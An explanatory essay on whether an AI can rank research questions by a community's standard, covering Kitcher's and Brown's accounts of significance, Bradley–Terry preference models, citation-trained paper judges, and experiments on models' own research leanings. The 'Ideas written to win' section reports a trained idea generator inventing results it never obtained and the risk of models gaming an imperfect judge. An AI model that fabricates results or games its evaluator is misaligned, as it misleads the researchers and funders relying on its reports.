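# Applying a human standard of research significance without having interests of one's own

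## What makes a research question significant, and what counts as having an interest

A research question is significant to the degree that it is worth pursuing, given what some group of people cares about. The group's standard is whatever determines which questions it counts as more or less significant, whether or not anyone has written it down. A funding agency applies a standard when it chooses among proposals, and so does a supervisor who steers a student away from a dull thesis topic. An AI system that sorted research questions for people would also have to apply one. To do so, it might only need to represent accurately what people care about, or it might also need aims of its own, especially when a question is unlike any it has met before.

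A ranker, human or machine, might have three questions on its list: how a malaria parasite resists a drug, whether a certain conjecture about prime numbers holds, and how many grains of sand lie on a given beach. All three have true answers. Doctors need the first and mathematicians want the second, but nobody would fund work on the third. Even an exact count provided for free would interest hardly anyone, so the expense of counting doesn't explain the difference. The same count of the same sand might become worth something if an engineer needed to know how fast the beach was eroding.

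### Kitcher's argument that significance depends on interests

Most of the philosophical debate described here starts from Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Kitcher argues that science aims at significant truth, not just any truth, and that significance depends on what particular people, with a particular history, want and wonder about. Matthew Brown's *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (2010) sets out the argument in detail before attacking it. Kitcher starts by comparing science to mapmaking. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out hills, which suits passengers but makes it useless to hikers. He sees no good reason to believe in an ideal atlas that would serve every purpose, or in a science that would record whatever is important regardless of anyone's interests.

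The analogy does not settle much by itself, since someone could reply that science, unlike map-making, has a single goal. So Kitcher considers what that goal might be, such as finding the laws of nature, giving a unified account of nature, or discovering the fundamental causal processes. He asks of each, "What would be so valuable about gaining that?" and finds it hard to answer once he sets practical and religious answers aside. He takes most seriously the goal of objective understanding, which science would reach by providing explanations. This goal could rank questions without reference to anyone's interests only if it separated the important explanations from an endless supply of unimportant ones.

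One way to define significance without appealing to human interests is to suppose that all the sciences reduce to a few basic theories, and that the facts those theories describe matter most. Kitcher answers that much of biology and psychology does not reduce like this, and that a reduction can miss what people wanted to know. For example, explaining a trend in the numbers of boys and girls born by selection pressure would advance people's understanding, but a biochemical account would not. Another way is to count the explanations in which a truth plays a part, but any truth plays a part in infinitely many. Kitcher concludes that science does give objective explanations, but only against a background of questions that people happen to ask.

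Because this is an argument by elimination, it shows only that the goals Kitcher examined cannot separate significant questions from insignificant ones, and a goal he did not consider might still do so. But it does put the burden on anyone who believes in an interest-free ranking to say what the ranking would be based on.

Kitcher is a realist about truth. He thinks interests affect which questions people ask, but not which answers are true. He imagines a chemist who insists that he is just out to analyse the molecules. Kitcher says nobody will find social values in the structure the chemist reports, but one can still ask why he is analysing those molecules and not others. Perhaps chemists first noticed them because an earlier generation wanted to protect workers from hazardous conditions. The present-day chemist may know nothing about this. He can evidently do good work on a question without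 sharing, or even having heard of, the interest that made it worth asking.

The significance of pure research also depends on what people care about. Kitcher grants that the most abstract work in particle physics may have no foreseeable uses, but equipment, time and talent are finite, and using them on one question leaves less for others. He gives the example of molecular biologists who persuaded the US Congress to pay for the Human Genome Project at about the time that physicists failed to get money for the superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator that would have cost roughly ten times as much. Both projects were likely to uncover many truths, so legislators had to decide how much they cared about medicine, the biotechnology industry and the ultimate constituents of matter, which no amount of physics or biology could have settled.

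People's interests can also make a question significant when no layperson has heard of it. Kitcher represents this with a "significance graph", in which arrows link questions, claims, techniques and practical goals, and a question inherits significance along the arrows that point to it. In his graph, the arrows start either from practical goals or from questions about which people are naturally curious. On this picture, the malaria question inherits its significance from the wish to cure people, the prime conjecture probably inherits most of its significance from curiosity, and no arrow leads to the question about the grains of sand.

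### Why truth alone does not rank questions

P. D. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, points out that a defender of interest-free significance would only postpone the problem of what makes a truth significant by saying that it matters insofar as it helps people discover further truths. A truth that speeds up the cataloguing of trivia is not important for that reason. The further truths must themselves be significant, and their significance then needs explaining. Saying that more truths are better than fewer does not help either, because almost any inquiry could lead to infinitely many truths, and weighing one such infinity against another requires already treating some truths as more significant. Magnus allows that one body of knowledge is better than another if it contains all of the other and something extra, but competing theories hardly ever stand in that relation,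 and the rule doesn't show how much the extra is worth.

Magnus also gives a historical example that seems more telling than the regress. Before anyone had found the bacillus that causes syphilis, researchers studied how the disease varied with climate and season, because the pattern might have been a clue to the cause. Once they had found the bacillus, the question stopped being significant. The facts about climate and season had not changed, but they were no longer connected to what people wanted, which was to understand and treat the disease.

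The best reply to the claim that inquirers want something besides truth comes from Nick Treanor's *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012). Philosophers often support that claim by noting that inquirers would prefer a truth about how stars form to a truth about the distance between two grains of sand. Treanor objects that nobody has shown these to be equal amounts of truth, and the sentence about stars may contain more. Someone who learns that a man has a daughter and a son learns more than someone who learns only that he has a daughter, and a sentence can carry this kind of complexity without using the word "and". Counting sentences is therefore a poor way to measure truth, just as counting swigs is a poor way to measure whisky.

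Treanor is right that the usual argument is too quick, and he does not claim to have shown more than that. He offers no measure of quantity of truth, so his point could not be used to rank questions. His point also fits badly with the syphilis case, where the answer presumably contained as much truth after the discovery as before. Even if an account of star formation contained more truth than one of drug resistance in malaria, a health charity would have no reason to move its money to astronomy.

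Philosophers disagree about whether believing trivial truths has any value, as Stephen Grimm describes in *Epistemic Normativity* (2009). Michael Lynch holds that believing any truth has some value for its own sake, even a truth about how many motes of dust lie on a desk, although other concerns nearly always outweigh it. Alvin Goldman and William Alston limit the value to topics that interest people, since they see none in learning the 323rd entry in the Wichita telephone directory. A ranker doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because even if Lynch is right that trivial truths have a little value, the ranker still has to find out what makes other truths worth more.

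Theodore Sider has a different suggestion, that beliefs are better when they capture the objective structure of the world as well as being true. Reuben Sass examines and rejects this view in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*. If "hydrium" means anything that is either hydrogen up to the start of 2016 or helium afterwards, it seems better to believe that an atom is helium than that it is hydrium, even where both beliefs are true. Sass explains the difference by significance instead, and argues that significance gets all its value from the value of truth. Both are concerned with how good a belief is as a representation of the world, which is a narrower question than what a group should investigate next. Sider's standard is also too permissive. One can describe the position of a single electron in terms that fit the world's structure as well as any, but for most electrons nobody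 would care to know it.

A final option is to accept that significance depends on values but deny that those values depend on anyone's preferences. Kitcher considers this view in *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of the same book. An objectivist about values could say that there is a right way to trade knowledge against health, or the present against the future, whatever people want. Kitcher doubts this because he finds it hard to separate what is good for a person from what that person prefers on reflection, but he admits that others may see how to work the idea out. Jeremy Simon (2006), in *The Proper Ends of Science*, argues that spelling out Kitcher's account ultimately requires moral concepts. If objectivism is true, a ranker could model a group's concerns perfectly and still recommend the wrong research. Even so, it would have applied the group's standard correctly, which is the ability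 in question here.

Kitcher (2013) later moved some way towards the good of people in general. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, he ties significance to collective well-being and counts a question as significant if an ideal discussion among informed, mutually engaged people would select it. He first excludes questions that are irrelevant to human well-being, which surely include the sand count, and questions whose public answers would be disastrous, such as how to build a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon from ingredients that anyone can buy. Even if an answer to the bomb question were true and led to many further truths, people would have excellent reason to hope that nobody published it.

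### Brown's objection

Brown agrees that significance depends on context, but he thinks Kitcher identified the wrong context. Following the pragmatist philosophers Charles Peirce and John Dewey, he holds that inquiry starts when something interrupts an activity. If a patient fails to recover on the usual antibiotic and the doctor no longer knows how to go on, the doctor has a genuine problem. A question that somebody merely writes down is a "paper" problem, however many arrows one could draw to it. For example, Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives people about everything. This possibility bears on every science, but no scientist worries about it.

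On Brown's account, the significance of a problem depends on how important the interrupted practice is and how badly the problem disturbs it. A slight uncertainty about the side effects of vaccines can matter a great deal because vaccination is so important. Links to established questions are not necessary for significance. Brown lists evolutionary theory, computer science and climatology among the fields that attracted intense interest before they had many such links.

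The sand count is no more significant on this account than on Kitcher's, since no one's activity has stalled for lack of it. Significance also still depends on human interests, because a practice has to be important *to* somebody, but the objection means that a ranker has to know more. Brown says that understanding how significant a problem is requires close knowledge of the practice and some sympathetic connection with the people whose work the problem disrupts. He leaves open the important question of whether the ranker must feel this sympathy or only needs an accurate picture of their trouble.

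### Three things "having interests" can mean

So far, this section has discussed the interests of the people who want the research. The ranker may have interests too, and in its case the word has several meanings.

An *interest of one's own* is a preference about how the world turns out that the ranker holds on its own behalf, not someone else's. For example, a woman with recurring malaria might rank a health charity's list of questions in the order she would like them answered, because she wants to get well and not because she wants to help the charity. If her order matches the charity's exactly, she has an interest of her own without having adopted anyone else's aim or departed from the charity's standard.

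An *adopted aim* is one that a person takes on for someone else's sake, as a consultant takes on a client's. Suppose an accountant who finds mathematics tedious agrees to help a foundation decide which work on prime numbers to support. She asks the foundation's mathematicians what their aims are, corrects her list when they object, and ends up ranking the projects as they would. She does not personally care whether any conjecture is true. She wants her fee, but it is the same whichever project is chosen.

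A *leaning* is a stable tendency to rank things differently from the group's standard, and it need not have an aim behind it. A scoring formula that adds a point for every earlier paper on a topic will consistently rank new fields lower than the group would. The formula has this leaning even though it has no preferences and doesn't serve anyone's purposes as the accountant does.

These are easy to confuse. If an AI system keeps overrating questions about computers, that is evidence only of a leaning, but someone who notices it may decide that the system has interests of its own. The opposite mistake is to assume that a system with no interests of its own has no aims. The accountant has no interests of her own in the matter, but she is clearly trying to achieve something.

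### The two positions

Her trying is an example of goal-directed commitment. Such a commitment is a standing aim, either one's own or adopted, that guides choices across occasions and adjusts to obstacles. The disagreement is about whether ranking questions well requires this kind of commitment.

On one view, modelling interests is enough to judge significance. This means representing what others care about well enough to predict or reproduce their judgments. Magnus's reading of Kitcher gives this view some support. On that reading, people choose their basic concerns, and experts then use the best scientific knowledge available to work out which research questions bear on them. The experts' task is factual, so a ranker that knew the concerns and the connections could work out what matters to the group, just as a person can find a route on a subway map without wanting to go anywhere. For a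 new kind of question, the ranker would predict what the group would say after thinking it over.

According to the other position, new cases require goal-directed commitment. Many rules fit any record of past judgments, but they give different answers for questions that resemble nothing in the record. A committed ranker has a reason to choose among the rules, since she can ask which one would serve the people concerned, look for what she does not know, and drop a rule of thumb that has stopped working. Defenders of this position can cite Magnus's point that a significance graph shows that projects matter but not how much each one matters compared with the others. They can also cite Brown's new fields, which had few arrows to follow. Kitcher adds that ideas of significance change during the research, so a measure fixed in advance may differ greatly from the one people would apply afterwards.

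Neither position requires the ranker to have interests of its own, because adopting an aim is enough for commitment. They differ over whether better information about the people or the science would correct every mistake the ranker makes about new questions. It would if modelling is enough, but if commitment is necessary, some mistakes would remain however good the information was.

Designers of non-agentic AI, such as those who proposed Scientist AI, want systems that explain and predict without having goals, partly so that the systems have none to pursue against people's wishes. If ranking new research questions requires a lasting goal, these designers must either leave the ranking to people or give the system the kind of goal they wanted to avoid.

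## Learning a community's standard from its past choices

Even if modelling a community's interests is enough for ranking research questions, the ranker still has to find out what those interests are. Few groups could write down their whole standard, but most leave a record of choices, such as the proposals they funded and the papers they cited. Developers can train a *preference model* on this record to predict which of two items the group would prefer.

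### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to place a question's significance on a scale from 0 to 100. They find it easier to pick which of two questions they would sooner see answered. The Bradley–Terry model turns these picks into a scale. It gives each question a score, s, and makes the chance that people prefer the first of two questions depend on the difference between their scores:

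P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Suppose the question of how a malaria parasite resists a drug scores 1.2, and the question of how mosquitoes choose whom to bite scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69, so the malaria question has about a 69% chance of being chosen over the mosquito question. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

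In practice, analysts start from the choices and work back to the scores that make those choices most probable. Ernst Zermelo did this for chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many arguments that lead to the same formula. One relies on the assumption that odds multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds favour the malaria question over the mosquito question by e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. If the odds favour the mosquito question over a third question by the same amount, they must favour the malaria question over the third by about 5 to 1, even if nobody has compared the two. A few comparisons per question can therefore put a long list in order.

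The assumption can fail because preferences can be circular. A foundation might prefer a vaccine study to a theory of immunity because the study is more useful, prefer the theory to a mapping project because the theory is deeper, and prefer the mapping project to the vaccine study because mapping is cheaper. No three scores can reproduce all three preferences. If the preferences were equally strong, the model would give all three projects the same score.

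The record also omits the reasons for a choice. Under the model, an analyst who knows which items were compared needs only each item's number of wins to estimate the scores. A reviewer may have picked the vaccine study out of concern for patients or because she knew the applicant, and her choice counts as one win either way. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reason for a recorded preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it.

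A list of scores also doesn't help with a new question, because a question that nobody has compared with others has no score. A preference model has to rank it based on what the question is about.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built a preference model of this kind for research papers. By "scientific taste" they mean the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they define impact by citations. If cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication, and E stands for the expected value, the paper's potential impact is

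I(p) = lim (N → ∞) of E(c₁(p)) + E(c₂(p)) + … + E(c_N(p))

This is the total number of citations the paper is expected to gather over an unlimited future. That total may be infinite for both papers in a pair, so Tong and colleagues compare the running totals instead. Even when both totals grow without limit, the gap between them can level off or grow steadily in one paper's favour.

Nobody can observe an unlimited future, so the training labels come from citation counts to date. Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers, published through 2024, from arXiv, a repository where researchers post their work. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time, and kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics. In each pair, the more-cited paper is labeled as preferred.

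They then trained several language models as judges. A judge receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and an instruction to determine which "has a higher citation count". It writes out some reasoning and ends with A or B, rather than calculating Bradley–Terry scores. During training, the judge produces eight answers for each pair, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then makes answers with rewards above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the pair provides no training signal.

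In the last stage, the trained judge supplies the reward for a second model, which proposes research ideas. This model receives the title and abstract of an existing paper and writes eight candidate follow-ups, each with a title and abstract of its own. The judge compares every candidate with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and each candidate's reward is its win rate:

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × the sum of s(oᵢ, oⱼ) over all j ≠ i

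Here G is the number of candidates, and s(oᵢ, oⱼ) is 1 if candidate i beats candidate j and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals scores 5/7, or about 0.71. This score is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that when all competitors meet equally often, the model ranks them in the same order as their win-loss records.

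### How well the judge predicts

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues showed the judge each test pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, not 50%, and a model that always picks the first paper scores zero. This helps explain some large gains among the weaker models. One small model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and part of that rise must come from learning to choose the same paper in both orders.

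The best judge, trained from a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, reached 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, scored 81.6% without any training on these pairs. The gap of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. Comparing the judge with its own untrained version is more informative.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
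|---|---|---|---|
| Papers like those in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The result for 2025 papers deserves more weight than the headline figure, because a language model may already have read that an older paper became famous. When the judge compared a 2018 software library, Open3D, with a rival paper, it wrote in its reasoning that the library had more than 10,000 citations, so it was recalling the library's success rather than predicting it. The judge could not have done this for papers that appeared after the release of the untrained model, yet it still scored 81.4% on pairs from September to December 2025. However, the citation counts for this test date from July 2026, so the judge was predicting success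 within about a year and a half at most.

Tong and colleagues trained a separate judge on computer science alone to see whether the judgement carries over to other fields. It improved on the untrained model by 3.4 points in mathematics, 6.5 in physics and 7.2 in a mixed group that includes economics and statistics. The full judge, trained on all fields, had gained 9.8, 16.8 and 13.5 points. So roughly a third to a half of the full judge's gain in these fields seems to come from what they share with computer science, and the rest from what is specific to each field. On biology preprints, from a repository absent from the training data, the full judge gained only 5.6 points, or nine pairs.

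The peer-review test used submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The judge scored 88.5% on pairs drawn from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Funders seldom need help with choices between papers that far apart in quality. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that models could separate papers that experts recommended from papers they did not, but had difficulty telling several levels of quality apart.

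Tong and colleagues also tried to rule out simple explanations. In 541 pairs, both papers had the same computer-science professor as an author and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another 245 pairs, the two abstracts were close in topic. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so famous professors and popular subfields can't fully explain the improvement.

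These tests are good evidence that the judge learned something general about which papers researchers cite. But they all used papers similar in kind to earlier ones, so they leave open the philosophical question of whether an outsider to a standard can extend it to cases unlike any in the record.

### Citations as a stand-in for significance

According to *SciImpact* (2026), citations are the usual proxy for scientific impact, and most studies rely on a single proxy. Using citations makes some sense because they often mark where one piece of work draws on another, like the arrows in Kitcher's significance graph, and a result that many researchers build on probably matters to them.

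A citation count records the choices of people who write papers, but not the practical goal or curiosity that led to the research. A patient with drug-resistant malaria has a stronger interest than anyone in research on the disease, but citation counts leave her out because she doesn't write papers. At best, labels based on citations reveal researchers' standard, which may differ from that of a health charity or the public that pays for the work.

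Even researchers' citations depend on more than what they care about. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied the daily lists in which arXiv announces new papers, where each list's order is visible for a single day. Authors who want the top place submit just after the afternoon deadline, and their papers are well cited, partly because authors tend to promote their better work. To isolate the effect of visibility, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that reached the top without their authors trying, for instance because few people had submitted early that day. In astrophysics, these papers later had a median citation count 44% higher than papers lower down. The figures were 38% and 71% in two branches of theoretical particle physics. The difference persisted for years.

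An advantage of this size is enough to create a training label. If two equally good papers would each have earned 20 citations, and luck gives one of them 44% more, the counts become 20 and about 29. That pair just clears both of Tong and colleagues' thresholds, so it would enter the training set with the luckier paper marked as better. (The main test requires a gap of at least 32 citations and 50%, which would exclude it.)

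Luck of this kind probably does limited harm. Nothing in a title or abstract reveals where a paper stood on a list, so the judge cannot learn to predict it, and over many pairs it should mostly cancel out. Visibility that leaves traces in the text is worse, because the judge can learn to reward it. One test pair set Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models against a paper on a tool for extracting information from scientific documents. The judge correctly chose the Gemini report, and its reasoning listed "Institutional and Brand Influence" and the "brand power" of the product. In another pair, it favoured a report on a high-scoring language model over a formally verified method for learning trajectories, on the grounds that the first topic was trending and the second was niche. A model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer, but brand and trendiness are sensible predictors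 of citations and poor reasons for thinking a question worth pursuing. Matching papers by author and topic would not remove these influences, since one professor can write both a fashionable paper and an unfashionable one on neighbouring topics.

Labels based on early citations can also misjudge work that people recognise late. Suppose hardly anyone cites a paper for ten years, and then a field grows out of it. Tong and colleagues define potential impact by citations over an unlimited future, so this paper's would be high. But they label papers by their citation count on a particular date, which for a paper from late 2024 meant only about a year of citations. A judge would therefore receive a reward of 1 for dismissing the paper and 0 for recognising its promise. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss delayed impact and suggest modelling how they build up over time. That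 might help where slow starts follow a pattern, but it would help less with new fields like those on Brown's list, which had few citations at first.

Other labels avoid some of these faults. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on journal prestige and authors' networks, and aren't available when someone is deciding whether an idea deserves attention. They used journals' publication decisions instead. They reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, then trained models to predict which of four journal tiers had published each one. In management research, their best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members,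 and 25% for guessing.

The result is striking, but answers were scored against the journal's tier, so an editor who thought that a top journal had published a dull idea was marked wrong. Gong and colleagues themselves call the tier a proxy for the work's true quality. The experiment shows that a model can predict what a field's institutions do better than a few of the field's leading members can, but not that it judges ideas better.

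Some proxies are further from what anyone cares about. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses as its gold standard an index of "research taste" that gives 29.5% of its weight to citations and 15.3% to the journal's standing. Another 10.1% depends on the number of authors and countries, so recruiting co-authors abroad would raise the same paper's score.

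Any single label also represents a community as having one standard. A 69% chance in the Bradley–Terry model could mean that everyone is somewhat unsure, or that 69% of people are certain of one answer and the rest are certain of the other. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare research proposals, and two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. Fan and colleagues adapted their own group-level model to each researcher, using 15 of that person's choices. The adapted model scored 0.693 on a confidence-weighted measure of accuracy, compared with 0.644 when they started from Tong and colleagues' judge and 0.583 when they started from a general-purpose judge.

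Citation training therefore seems to help somewhat in predicting what individual researchers prefer. Personal tailoring added surprisingly little on average, since Fan and colleagues' own group-level model already scored 0.680 without it. With seven people and ten test pairs each, none of these differences is very reliable. But where researchers do make opposite choices, no single ranking can match them all, and someone has to decide whose preferences it should follow.

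### Ideas written to win

The second model's results look even better than the judge's. Tong and colleagues had the trained 30-billion-parameter version and its untrained counterpart each propose a follow-up idea for the same 200 papers, then asked three other language models which idea would get more citations. By majority vote, the trained model won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on papers published after those in its training set.

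As a control, Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, and the resulting model still beat its untrained counterpart 73.0% of the time. Most of the first figure's improvement over an even split thus came from training to score well with a language model. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points on the first set of papers and 12.5 on the later set.

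Tong and colleagues note among their limitations that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The panel of three evaluating models had reached 84.4% accuracy on pairs of real papers, but those abstracts described work that somebody had done, while the generated abstracts only appear to. One describes a financial reasoning system that reduced errors in live market simulations, though no one had built the system or run the simulations. The untrained model also invented results, probably because the instructions asked for something like a typical academic abstract. A reward based on comparing abstracts does nothing to discourage invented results and may well encourage them, since an idea sounds better when it appears to have already worked.

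*TIGER* (2026), which describes a method for tailoring ideas to a particular researcher, warns that a model trained against an imperfect judge can get high scores through polished descriptions, repackaged literature or unsupported claims of completed experiments. The risk is greater than when a judge only sorts existing papers, because researchers did not write those papers for the judge, whereas training pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

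### Whether reward gives the judge an interest

In this kind of training, the "reward" is a number in the formula that determines how to adjust the model. The word suggests something the judge wants, but the judge still answers A or B after training, when nobody calculates the number any more. If Tong and colleagues had reversed every label, the same procedure would have produced a judge that picked the less cited paper.

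The judge's training did not require it to have interests of its own. The citation counts were fixed before the judge saw a pair, so it could not earn a reward by making one paper more successful than the other. Training sometimes produces unintended tendencies, and accuracy figures alone cannot prove that the judge has no wishes about science. But a tendency to overrate well-known brands does not require such wishes, since a learned association between brands and citations is enough to explain it.

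The judge does not have an adopted aim in the full sense either. The accountant corrected her list when the foundation's mathematicians objected, but if researchers complained that the judge was rewarding fashion, it would keep predicting citations until somebody retrained it. The people who chose citations as the label, set the thresholds and checked for bias were the ones trying to serve the community's standard. The second model comes a little closer to having an aim, because it learned to produce whatever would win, but it writes one proposal at a time and does not pursue anything from one proposal to the next.

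This supports the view that modelling a community's standard is enough to apply it, at least for familiar kinds of work. A system with no evident stake in science learned to predict much of what researchers go on to cite. Its errors about fashionable work and work recognised late come largely from using citations as the label, and a better label might correct them without giving the system a goal.

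A system can influence an outcome in which it has no interest. If funders relied on the judge, the work it favoured would get money and attention, and then probably citations, which would make the judge look right. Language models may already be affecting citation counts by helping researchers write. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which eleven models and eight experts received the same prompts. The models concentrated their citations on certain papers in a way that the experts detectably did not. A judge trained on future citation counts could learn the citation patterns of earlier models as though they were researchers' preferences.

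## When the system's own leanings enter the ranking

Citation labels at least specify, however imperfectly, which standard a judge should apply. Many people who want research questions ranked will instead instruct a general-purpose language model. The model may rank by tendencies it acquired in earlier training while appearing to apply the requested standard. To test for this, researchers need cases where they know what the people concerned chose and where the model had a plausible alternative.

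### Eighty choices of what to do next

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, built 80 such cases from 19 machine-learning papers that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026, after the tested models' stated training cutoffs. Each case gives a project's goal, the hypotheses tested and the main results, then offers two possible next directions. The paper's authors recommended one of them. The other comes from the future-work suggestions of a similar paper, and Trehan and Chopra kept it only if a language model judged it plausible and clearly different from the original authors' suggestions.

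In one case, software agents search biomedical papers to answer questions. The authors wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Both ideas are reasonable, and the project's results don't settle which should come first.

Eight models saw every pair in both orders. Trehan and Chopra call the result author alignment when a model picks the authors' direction both times, stable divergence when it picks the alternative both times, and unstable choice when its answer changes with the order. Random choice would produce these results 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, respectively.

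Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors most often, in 67.5% of pairs, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick least often, in 45.0%. Stable divergence ranged from 15.0% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. These cases might reveal a leaning because the model chose the alternative regardless of its position on the page.

The 169 stable divergences were clustered. Six or more models diverged from the authors on 11 of the 80 pairs, but we would expect fewer than one such pair if each model's divergences had fallen at random. Either the models share a leaning or the alternative was better in some of these pairs. A crude preference for whatever resembles the project description doesn't explain the divergences, because 76.9% of them occurred on pairs where the authors' direction resembled it more.

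The divergences also had something of a pattern. In 47 of them, the model chose to test the existing method at a larger scale or in new settings when the authors had recommended another kind of work. Only nine went the opposite way. One paper proposed building its method for adapting language models into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro preferred to test how well the method generalised, and in its written reasoning it treated the paper's plan as mere engineering. A ranker with this leaning would poorly serve a foundation that wanted working tools. But Trehan and Chopra did not count how often each kind of swap was available, so the 47 may partly reflect which alternatives the models saw.

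### Choosing and predicting

The prompt asked which direction the project "should" pursue next. It did not tell the models to apply the authors' standard, so a model that chose differently was not disobeying an instruction. Trehan and Chopra therefore tried a more direct test, giving the models the same projects and options but asking them to predict which direction the researchers behind the work would choose.

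If a model knows what the authors want but prefers something else, it should switch to the authors' direction when asked for a prediction. If it has misjudged the authors, its answer should stay the same. Trehan and Chopra reran seven of the models, each on its own stable divergences, 157 in total. (Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available to them.) The models kept the alternative in 114 cases, gave order-dependent answers in 32, and reversed to the authors' direction in only 11.

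They also made three smaller changes to the original prompt, which show how much the answers move when nobody asks for a prediction.

| Change to the prompt | Divergences retested | Kept | Became unstable | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the authors' choice | 157 | 72.6% | 20.4% | 7.0% |
| Remove the research-assistant role | 169 | 73.4% | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| Remove the research goal | 169 | 66.9% | 26.0% | 7.1% |
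| Reword the question | 169 | 80.5% | 17.8% | 1.8% |

On average, asking for a prediction changed the answers about as much as deleting the line that gave the model its role. Most of the divergences therefore don't look like cases where a model could predict the authors' choice but gave a different answer.

Two models may be exceptions. GPT-5.2 Pro reversed 5 of its 24 divergences when asked to predict, though it had never reversed more than one under the smaller changes. Claude Opus 4.5 reversed 3 of 21. The other five models reversed a combined 3 of 112. One of the Opus reversals concerned a multi-agent "scientific assistant" that routed requests to the right agent 90% of the time. When choosing, Opus reasoned that errors would compound, leaving only about 35% of ten-step tasks successful, and picked work on keeping agents on track over long tasks. When predicting, it cited a weak component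 reported in the paper and picked the authors' plan to improve how the system coordinates its agents. If these stated reasons produced the answers, Opus could distinguish its own view of the project from the authors'.

Another, less innocent explanation for the 72.6% is that a model may first decide which direction is better and then assume that the authors agree, much as relatives deciding for an incapacitated patient may project their own wishes. Its leaning would then cause its mistaken prediction. The rerun can't rule this out. It also left out the pairs on which a model had originally agreed with the authors, and some of those answers might have turned into wrong predictions. So it's unclear whether the models correctly predict the authors' judgments any more often than they share them.

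### How often people diverged

Ten people, mostly with bachelor's degrees and a few years' experience of machine learning, tried 23 of the pairs in a pilot. They declined to choose in 13 of 108 responses and chose the authors' direction in 58 of the other 95 (61.1%). On three pairs, everyone who made a choice rejected the authors' direction.

Each person saw a pair in only one order, so Trehan and Chopra do not compare this figure directly with the models' results. A rough comparison is possible if half of a model's unstable choices count as agreement, since each matched the authors' direction in exactly one of the two orders. The models then agreed with the authors 55% to 76% of the time, averaging about 64%. The people answered only a subset of the pairs, but nothing here suggests that the models disagreed with the authors more than human outsiders did.

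Authors' plans are also an unreliable measure of which research is better. A team may recommend a direction because it has the right equipment or a student who needs a project, even though the alternative may well be the better research. The sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's agreement runs from 57% to 77%, and all 19 papers come from machine learning. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The experiment's method, especially its comparison between choosing and predicting, is more useful than its percentages.

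### Proposals against a field's next papers

A community's later publications record its choices more broadly than the plans of 19 teams do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers the same communities published between January and August 2026.

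They first compared what the proposals and papers cite. The overlap between two documents is

J = (papers that both cite) / (papers that at least one of them cites)

If a proposal cites 20 papers, a published paper cites 30, and 10 appear on both lists, J is 10/40, or 0.25. Zhong and colleagues find the closest published paper for each proposal and average those overlaps, then do the same in reverse, finding the closest proposal for each published paper. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is high only if both are high. Agents therefore can't score well by concentrating their proposals in one popular area of a field.

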